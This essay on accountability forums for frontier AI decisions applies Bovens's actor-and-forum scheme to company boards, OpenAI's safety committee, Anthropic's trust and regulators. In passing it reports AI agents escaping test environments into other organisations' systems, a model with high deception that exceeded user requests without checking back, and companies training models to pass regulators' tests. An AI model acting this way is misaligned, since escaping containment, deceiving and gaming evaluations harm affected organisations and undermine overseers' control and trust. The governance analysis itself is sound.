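# Accountability forums for decisions to train and deploy frontier AI

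## Responsibility, answerability and what makes a forum real

An accountability forum is a person or body to which someone must explain their conduct, and which can question the explanation, judge it and attach consequences to the judgement. A parliament does this to ministers, and a medical tribunal does it to doctors. A handful of AI companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the same companies warn that such models could help people make weapons or break into computer systems. Sometimes a company knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. It is an open question who should have to answer for that decision, and to which body.

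"Going ahead" can mean three things. A company may start a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. It may deploy the model internally, for use by its own staff and automated systems, often to write code. Or it may release the model to customers and the public. Outsiders normally hear about a release, since the company wants customers, and a safety report often comes out at about the same time. They seldom hear that a training run has started. They tend to learn of internal deployment afterwards, from the documents that accompany a release, from a leak, or because something went wrong, as when OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Public argument about a model therefore tends to begin after the company has trained it and may have been using it for months.

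*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier systems, sets a demanding test of two questions for any organisation that builds or uses one. The first is who inside the organisation can stop the training or deployment. The power to recommend a halt, ask for a delay or publish concerns does not count. The second is which named person or body owned the decision if the system is deployed despite a serious warning and causes harm. "The organisation" is not an acceptable answer. The paper draws a comparison with a rocket launch, where the controller polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

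Stop authority is the power to prevent or halt a training run, an internal use or a release, and it is distinct from owning the decision. Outsiders know whom to ask when a decision has a named owner, but someone still needs the standing to ask, and the owner needs a reason to reply.

### Conscience or correction

Scholars of public administration had a version of this argument about civil servants in 1940 and 1941. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that modern government had become too technical for legislators to direct in detail, and that officials made policy while they carried it out. In his view, their professional conscience mainly kept them in check, along with the opinion of fellow experts who could tell sound work from bad. Friedrich still wanted officials to respond to the public. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) quotes the demand for "responsiveness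 to commonly felt needs and wants" in place of subservience.

In 1936 the British political scientist Herman Finer called subservience the official's "first commandment". Replying to Friedrich in 1941, he distinguished two meanings of "responsibility", an inward sense of moral obligation and an arrangement in which X must account to somebody else, Z, for Y. Finer thought the inward sense unreliable by itself, because officials can sincerely misjudge what the public wants and conscience weakens when nobody outside can correct or punish them. He held that elected representatives had to keep the power to correct and punish officials.

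Responsibility means having a duty and caring about doing it well, whether or not anyone checks. Answerability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum.

Friedrich's case is, if anything, stronger for frontier AI than it was for the civil service. The people who best understand a model work for the company that made it, and few legislators could interpret its test results unaided. A company that hires serious safety researchers and asks the public to trust them is making Friedrich's argument. But the argument shows only that the experts are inside the company, which Finer could accept without changing his position. A researcher's conscience can't prevent a bad decision if the chief executive can overrule the researcher, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is conscientious or just good at publicity. The experts' knowledge is a reason to make them explain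 themselves to someone, but a poor reason to let them make the final decision.

There is a similar quarrel in business. Donald Nordberg, in *Filling empty vessels* (2024), recalls the 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg, where Kofi Annan, then the United Nations Secretary-General, told delegates that "responsibility" summed up everything they hoped to achieve. A rival camp there wanted a binding agreement that would make multinational companies directly liable. Nordberg doubts that anyone can now settle what the two words mean in corporate use and advises directors to live with the ambiguity. That may be workable in a strategy discussion, but on the day of a release a director has to know whether the company wants advice or a decision.

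Using the word "accountability" too broadly can make outside scrutiny look less important than it is, as Richard Mulgan of the Australian National University warned in 2000. In *'Accountability'*, Mulgan wrote that the core of accountability is being called to account for one's actions. People had extended the word to officials' inner sense of duty, institutions that control officials without calling them to account, ways of making officials responsive to public wishes, and democratic discussion among citizens in which nobody answers for anything. In AI, the counterparts are, respectively, a company's safety culture, limits on the export of chips, a public consultation on how a chatbot should behave, and a national conversation about the technology. These may all be worth having, but if they count as accountability, a company with a good safety culture can call itself accountable when nobody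 is in a position to question it.

The meaning of "accountability" continued to stretch. Bovens reports a survey which found that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in the title, though most hardly used the word again. In *Accountability*, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg (2009) counted well over a hundred usages and subtypes in the scholarly literature and wondered whether it was already too late to stop the stretching.

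### An actor, a forum and three phases

Bovens, who taught public administration at Utrecht, responded with a deliberately narrow definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, each of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum is entitled to ask questions and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, derives its five elements from Bovens's scheme. In *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Andrew Kun uses the scheme's phases to ask how people could hold an AI system, or whoever is responsible for it, to account.

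Accountability to a forum has three phases. First, the actor informs the forum. An AI company about to release a model would hand over its test results, including the bad ones, and its reasons for going ahead. Second, the forum and the company debate. The forum asks why the company cut a test short, or why it accepted a risk that its own staff had flagged, and the company has to reply. Third, the forum approves or condemns the company's account, and may impose consequences. Kun observes that work on accountable AI concentrates on requests for information and the responses to them, and often leaves out debate. That is a serious omission, because questioning lets a forum find out what a well-written document has left out.

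Bovens's definition of accountability requires only the possibility of consequences, which in his view separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a penalty that someone other than the forum imposes, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

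Kun says more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction. Lindberg asks for less than either in one respect, because the forum must be able to punish a refusal to explain but need not be able to punish the decision itself. Suppose a regulator can fine a company for withholding its safety report but can do nothing about a reckless release that the company has fully and honestly reported. That company is accountable by Lindberg's test. Most people worried about the release would want more, so it helps to check which of the two powers a forum has.

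Bovens also sorted forums by kind. He had public bodies in mind, so the right-hand column here is a translation.

| Kind of forum | Examples for a public body | Nearest equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, parties, voters, the media | A legislative committee that calls executives to testify |
| Legal | Civil, administrative and criminal courts | A court hearing a claim for damages |
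| Administrative | Inspectors, audit offices, ombudsmen, supervisory authorities | A regulator, or an external auditor that checks the company's safety claims |
| Professional | Professional associations and disciplinary tribunals | Little: AI engineers have no tribunal like the one that judges doctors |
| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients, citizens' panels | Campaign groups, customers, panels of users |

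These forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so one may praise what another condemns. Bovens argues that courts give the least ambiguous verdicts because they apply detailed legal standards. That advantage is smaller where the law on frontier models lacks detail. Social forums are the least certain to count as real forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction a company and may not be definite bodies that it could report to.

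The table does not include the company's own board, though Lindberg's typology covers relations of this sort as business accountability. Shareholders hold executives to account and can, in principle, require any information about the business. According to Lindberg, they judge executives by profit.

Three years after publishing that definition, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, it is a quality of the actor, close to openness and fairness, and people who study it ask whether the actor behaves well. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement, and they ask whether a forum can hold the actor to account afterwards. A company may be scrupulous without facing any forum, or careless despite facing several. When something goes wrong, a study of accountability as a virtue finds bad conduct, while a study of it as a mechanism finds a gap in the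 controls. Friedrich's official of good conscience fits mostly with virtue and Finer's insistence on correction with mechanism, though Bovens treats their dispute as one between rival ideas of the good official.

An accountability mechanism does not guarantee good conduct. Bovens cites scholars who warn of an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work. An AI company could fall into this trap by training its models to pass the specific tests its regulator uses.

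### Is it only a new name?

A sceptic could say that "actor" and "forum" are new labels for an old idea. Political theorists have long described accountability as something an agent owes to a principal. Citizens, for example, give power to a government, which must account for how it uses that power. Lindberg traces this idea to John Locke. Lindberg's own core definition has nearly the same parts as Bovens's but uses the older terms: an agent, a domain in which the agent has discretion, a principal, a right to demand explanation and a right to sanction.

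The sceptic is right about some relationships. When a board appoints the chief executive who answers to it, "principal" describes the board as well as "forum" does. But Bovens points out that many forums are not principals. A court never delegated anything to the official it tries, and a medical tribunal did not hire the doctor. Lindberg calls an ombudsman a principal. This stretches the word, because his own timeline begins with the principal transferring decision-making power to the agent, and ombudsmen delegate nothing to the officials they investigate.

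The difference matters for AI because no public body transferred to a company the power to build a frontier model. The company raised money and built one. Its principals are its investors and directors, so looking only at principals leaves out everyone else who might bear the harm. The actor-and-forum wording is a modest improvement because it leaves open who may demand an explanation. A regulator, a court or an injured bystander can be considered as a forum without first proving that it once held the power in question.

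### Looking back and holding back

The theory has a harder problem with stop authority. In Bovens's account, accountability is retrospective, in that the actor explains itself after the fact. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which reviews the idea across several disciplines, lists this among the few points on which scholars broadly agree. The power to block a release applies beforehand, so it is strictly a form of control, a wider category that includes orders, financial incentives and laws as well as accountability. Much control requires no explanation from anyone. For example, a statute that capped the size of training runs would restrain every company it covered without requiring any executive to justify anything.

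This is awkward because the harms people fear most from frontier models could not be repaired afterwards. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a fine comes too late. A company also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it has let the public download them. People worried about such cases want a forum that can act beforehand, but the theory seems to treat acting beforehand as outside its subject.

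Bovens's own article blurs this distinction, however. He includes a veto, by which the forum blocks or amends the decision, among the consequences an actor may face. He also describes ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee is not convinced. His example of an active parliament is Denmark's. The minister has not yet negotiated anything, but the committee can judge the position the minister has chosen.

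A release review can work in the same way. By the time a company proposes to release a model, it has chosen to train it, run some tests and skipped others, heard warnings from its own staff, and fixed some faults while accepting the rest. The forum asks the company to explain this conduct and questions the people involved. If the forum finds the testing inadequate, it can refuse the release until the company redoes the tests. The refusal is a consequence of the forum's judgement on past conduct, and it also controls what happens next. The forum needs stop authority to refuse a release, but it must also hear the company's reasons, because refusing without hearing them is bare control.

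The balance shifts from one decision to another. When a company wants to start a training run, a forum can review little except the company's plan and its record with earlier models, so a body that can forbid the run is close to exercising pure control. Before internal deployment, there are at least some test results. Before release, there are many more, often along with experience of using the model inside the company. A forum that waits for release therefore gets the fullest account, but only after the model has already been in use.

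A body with the authority to stop a model also shares in the decision when it clears one. If a regulator clears a model that then does serious harm, the regulator becomes an actor as well, and a legislature or a court will want its explanation. *Who Can Say No?* calls for a name behind every "yes", and that requirement applies to reviewers as much as to companies.

Backward-looking accountability can still help prevent harm. Bovens notes that people who expect a hostile verdict adjust their behaviour in advance, and Kun treats reward and punishment only as tools for steering future conduct. Kun's version of the process adds a final step in which the judgement leads to changes in the AI system. How much the prospect of a verdict changes a company's behaviour depends on whether the company believes that the verdict is coming and that it will hurt. That prospect is a weak defence against harm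 too large for any company to pay for, and the case for stop authority rests mainly on such harm.

### Five questions for any forum

The same practical test applies to a board, a regulator, an auditor and a court. It combines Bovens's elements with his later questions about whether a forum is independent and has serious powers to investigate and sanction.

1. Who is the actor? The forum needs a person or an organisation to question, and the model will not serve. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill: "Responsibility is null and void when nobody knows who is responsible." In a large company many people each contribute a little to a release, which scholars call the problem of many hands.

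2. What can the forum see? The company holds nearly all the information. A forum may have to take what the company selects, or it may be able to demand documents, interview staff and test the model for itself. It also matters whether it can see a training run and internal deployment, or only a release.

3. Can it judge independently? Appointment and pay are the obvious threats. The standard is a less obvious one. Lindberg argues that nobody can evaluate conduct without some settled idea of what is acceptable, and *LAAF* makes standards an element in their own right. Reviewers with no ties to a company can still find themselves applying a rulebook that the company wrote.

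4. What can it impose? The range runs from a published rebuke through dismissal and fines to a halted release. A forum with no penalties of its own may still be able to set off someone else's.

5. Does it act? Bovens's definition asks only that consequences be possible. Companies watch what a forum does, though, and a power that it never uses soon stops influencing anyone. Forum drift, a forum's failure to use the powers it has, therefore gets a question to itself.

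A press statement about a new model does not qualify as accountability. The company is the actor, but it addresses the public at large, chooses its own facts and owes nobody a reply. Bovens expressly excludes this kind of communication. He counts press conferences among the informal ways of giving account. They come a little closer because journalists can ask awkward questions and print the answers, although the company can still end one whenever it likes.

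A published safety report shows outsiders more, sometimes much more. It describes the tests run on a model and the risks the company found, and a specialist can learn a lot from it. Yet the company usually decides what to test and what to publish, and no particular body has to read the report, question it or rule on it. In Bovens's terms this is transparency, which is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If a law requires the report and a regulator can demand more or punish a false statement, the report becomes the first phase of a process that also includes the other two.

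An advisory panel adds debate, because its members can question the company's staff, perhaps with access to confidential results. Its independence is doubtful if the company picks the members and can decline to renew them. The fourth question raises greater doubt, since the company may release the model against the panel's advice. A panel can impose the informal kind of consequence that Bovens has in mind for ombudsmen if its terms of appointment let it publish its objections; otherwise it can only try to persuade the company.

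A committee of the company's board looks much more like a forum. It can summon the chief executive, who is a definite actor, and ask for any company document. If the board has delegated the authority, the committee can hold back a release, or a training run that no outsider knows about, and the full board can dismiss an executive who ignores the committee. On paper, the committee does well on the questions about information and consequences, and no outside body starts with as much access or power. The answers to the other two questions are less certain. Directors owe duties to the company whose decision they are judging, they may own shares in it, and they may have approved the strategy that made an early release attractive. No charter can guarantee that they will use their power against a release the company badly wants.

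## The case for company boards

Supporters of company boards can argue that a board is better placed than anyone else to stop a release, even if its directors might be too afraid to use that power. Every frontier company already has a board, which needs no new statute to act and has authority over training runs and internal deployment as well as releases.

Directors can, in principle, see everything in the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where a director may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A board's safety committee can ask for raw test results and, on the same day, question the researcher who ran the tests. It can also bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. A government agency would have to make a formal request for the same material, argue with the company's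 lawyers about trade secrets and then find someone able to interpret the answer. These steps take time, which matters if the model is already writing code on the company's own systems.

A board can also penalize the person who made the decision, because its main penalty is dismissing the chief executive. When a regulator fines a company, by contrast, the shareholders pay.

Directors already owe legal duties. Since the Caremark case in 1996, Delaware's courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's serious risks and act on warnings. Shareholders relied on that duty when they sued Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes. Such suits are hard to win, and directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public injured by a model can't sue a director for neglecting it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations,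 whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. These directors may give more weight to a bystander's safety, but the bystander has no right to make them do so.

### Self-policing as national policy

The US administration has made a version of this case its policy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

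Trump's reasoning was close to Carl Friedrich's argument about civil servants. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump told reporters that the models were very complex and that outsiders would struggle to get into them. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen so far, and he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who put the models to bad use. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A board can also adapt faster, because it can rewrite its rules at its next meeting. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that advances in the technology had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

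The models' complexity does not rule out outside scrutiny. The signatories seem to have accepted this, since the accord calls for each company to let in an external auditor. Trump's remark about catching wrongdoers doesn't help much with release decisions either, because the FBI can arrest someone for misusing a model only after the company has released it.

The accord's four layers resemble the way listed companies check their accounts: managers run the controls, an internal team tests them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of independent directors hears from everyone. The layers had no dates at first, but in early December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule.

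| Layer | Its job under the accord | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form a team by 31 December 2026 |
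| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

In financial reporting, the law backs each of these layers, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such backing. It says that companies "should" establish the four layers. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signatories committed to the measures whether or not Congress makes them law, but a company that breaks the commitment faces no penalty. Some of the deadlines are also soft. The companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

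Still, the dates have some use, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and bad publicity counts as a consequence in Bovens's scheme. The fourth layer has a more serious gap for anyone who wants a body that can say no. The board committee receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems, but the accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not call for the committee to have the power to block a release. A company could therefore adopt all four layers and leave that decision entirely to its chief executive.

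Some of the accord's supporters treated it as incomplete. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", but that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg said much the same. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump himself was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

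### How OpenAI decides on a release

On stop authority, OpenAI's arrangements go further than the accord. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, first assesses a model's risks and the planned safeguards. The group makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI's progress report on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, then makes the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Above the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, which can stop the release.

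That committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the committee's powers. The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

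The words about thresholds matter because written thresholds fall behind the models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds, dates from April 2025 and left the safeguards for the highest level of risk, "Critical", to a later update. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's governance, points out that OpenAI made this designation before it had written the missing safeguards into the framework. A body that could only check compliance would have had no written safeguards for that level to check Astra against, while directors with discretion could still refuse to approve it.

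Other clauses bar the commercial company's board from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. It may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A public official has some oversight of this arrangement, because the foundation must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. State AG Report describes parallel commitments in Delaware, where one of the conditions was the foundation's exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

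The committee's power over training is less clear than its power over release. The memorandum refers to the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment", but the explicit power to halt concerns releases. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, nor published the contract. Outsiders can't tell whether a large training run needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's promise to stop development once a model reaches a critical level in certain fields appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in the separate document it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, so enforcing the promise falls largely to OpenAI's own bodies.

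There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is probably the best evidence available to defenders of boards, because a committee of directors delayed releases, apparently without a public dispute. The testimony does not cover which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, so it is hard to say whether the committee prevented something dangerous or only improved the paperwork. LAist quotes Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, as expecting a "pretty active role" for the committee, and the two formal requests are at least consistent with that.

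The main structural weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. For most of the first year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board. As foundation directors, the others had to supervise a business they were helping to run. To address this, the memorandum requires the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, though the chair may attend its meetings and see its papers. It also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps to provide.

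Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which appears to meet the condition about a second director. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A rule against considering shareholders' interests is difficult to enforce because it depends on what a director was thinking.

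The committee also depends on staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The directors' right to demand any document is less useful if fewer people are writing relevant documents, or if staff become wary of speaking up after cases such as OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026.

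### Anthropic's trust and the founder-controlled companies

Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined but cannot choose a majority of the board.

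This design is appealing because the people who pick most of the directors don't profit from releasing a model early. Its weakness is that the trust acts indirectly. Trustees who think a release is reckless can replace directors, who can then instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but the model could be released before that happens. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders also helped choose the first trustees.

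It is less clear who decides on a particular model. Stokel-Walker found no plain answer in the prospectus that Anthropic issued for its listing, and Frazier could not recall seeing an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, was clearer in its October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised. Under that version, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough to deploy a model. They had to share a decision to go ahead with the board and the trust before acting on it, but they did not need the directors' consent. The directors could still have stopped a release through their ordinary power over the chief executive, but they would have had to take the initiative. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has an approval right written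 into a contract.

Google, Meta and xAI have neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. Under its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind sent its plans for dangerous capabilities to internal staff councils. Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive of Meta and controls most of its votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls. The argument from dismissal is weakest at companies like Meta and SpaceX, because a chief executive who controls the shareholders' vote can replace any director who tries to dismiss him. The accord calls for an independent board committee at every signatory, but the members of Meta's committee would keep their seats only as long as Zuckerberg wanted.

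### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all of the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

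The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, no shareholder could outvote it, and its duty was to a mission instead of to profit. It still lost, because employees and investors could have emptied the company of staff and the directors had no way to stop them.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also gave the staff almost no reasons, and might have kept more of them on their side by setting out their evidence. OpenAI has since given a named committee a specific power over releases, and an attorney general is monitoring the arrangement. Delaying one model also threatens far fewer people's livelihoods than removing the chief executive.

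The last point fits Kolter's testimony about delays that met no resistance. But a long halt to a flagship model would cost the same employees and investors a great deal, and by then many of them may have shares they can sell. OpenAI's leaders seem aware of this pressure. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would put off its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The events of 2023 suggest that a board can impose a consequence only if employees will accept it, and directors who expect to fail may not try.

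### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 with Bing users in India, without the required approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The New York Times reported the episode in 2024, drawing on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test and later confirmed it. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the missed approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

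Supporters of boards can point out that the Deployment Safety Board was a review panel, not a board of directors. It could not dismiss anyone, and its members could do little about a partner that went ahead without asking. The company could fix this by making the panel's approval a technical requirement, so that nobody can give users access to a model until the reviewers have signed off. The independent directors also eventually found out from a member of staff, whereas an outside regulator might never have heard.

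That reply works better for the panel than for the directors. The case for boards rests heavily on access, and these directors were not told in a six-hour meeting that another company had made their most important model available to the public. They were entitled to any document they asked for, but they did not know there was anything to ask about. Whether a committee does better today depends on what management has to report to it unprompted, and the memorandum is fairly weak on this. It guarantees Kolter, as chair, whatever safety information goes to the company's board, so he is guaranteed nothing if management tells that board nothing.

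### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

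This case fits the defenders' view with little difficulty. OpenAI gave up a major product, Astra 6.1, on safety grounds the day before its annual developer conference, while some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. The staff who ran the tests understood the results, and the company acted on them before any customer had the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for this but argues that no private company should be making the decision.

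OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, but the published accounts do not show whether the advisory group recommended the cancellation, Altman ordered it or Kolter's committee insisted on it. Under the company's normal procedure, Altman or a delegate would have decided unless the committee stepped in. If Altman decided alone, the episode is evidence that OpenAI's management can restrain itself, which is Friedrich's kind of responsibility. We would learn little about boards from it, because no forum would have questioned anyone. If the committee forced the decision, it would be the strongest example yet of a board stopping a frontier release.

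Defenders may say that the distinction makes no practical difference, since the model stayed off the market either way and Altman knew that the committee could have blocked it. They have a point, and a board that rarely has to use its veto may be working well. But the veto would also have gone unused if the committee had played no part in the decision, and Altman or a successor may be more eager to release the next model.

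Jackson raises another problem, which is that even an excellent board can examine and hold back only its own company's models. When OpenAI's directors hold a model back, Anthropic's directors may see a chance to gain customers, and Google, Meta and xAI have reasons to use the time to catch up.

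## The case for a public regulator

A public regulator could apply one rule to every company, so a company that held back a dangerous model would not lose customers to a less careful rival. On 14 September 2026, AI-related shares fell around the world after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, as Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). None of those leaders could slow the others, and rivals that agree to delay products risk breaking competition law, but a regulator's order would lawfully bind them all.

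A regulator can also compel evidence from every company. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model access to the internet. The contractor called it the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A regulator could question both companies, which no director of either could do, and then warn everyone else who runs such tests.

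Some people bear the risks of frontier AI without having agreed to them. A customer can leave an AI company, an investor can sell and an engineer can resign, but someone who catches a disease that a model helped to design never had a choice. A discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, allowing for the likelihood and size of each. The company is badly placed to make that judgement because it collects a good share of the benefits while strangers bear most of the catastrophic harm. An elected government has a better claim to make it, though that claim is weaker when the people affected live in other countries. The Bing users in India who received GPT-4 without the required approval in 2022, for example,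 had no vote in US or EU elections.

### Four regimes compared

No existing regulator has all of these powers. The table applies the five questions for any forum to the four main regimes that governments have adopted in Europe and the United States.

| Question | European Union | California | New York | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor? | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Frontier developers, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Companies that volunteer a closed model |
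| What can the forum see? | Documents on demand, and the model itself | Public safety reports, incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Public safety protocols and incident reports | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days |
| Can it judge independently? | Yes, with advice from outside scientists | Partly: each company writes its own safety framework | Partly, for the same reason | Doubtful: the executive branch applies a classified threshold |
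| What can it impose? | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop a release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; no power to stop a release | No licensing or preclearance |
| Does it act? | It has demanded information and may soon open formal cases | The law took effect in January 2026 | The law takes effect in January 2027 | Officials briefed companies in August 2026 |

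### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a public body the widest powers in the table. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

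The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. Officials can therefore hear about a large training run before it ends.

A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it sends the AI Office its safety framework and, at around the time it releases a model, a report containing the test results and its reasons for going ahead. This is close to the first phase of accountability in Bovens's scheme. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

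- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. It still has to comply with the Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

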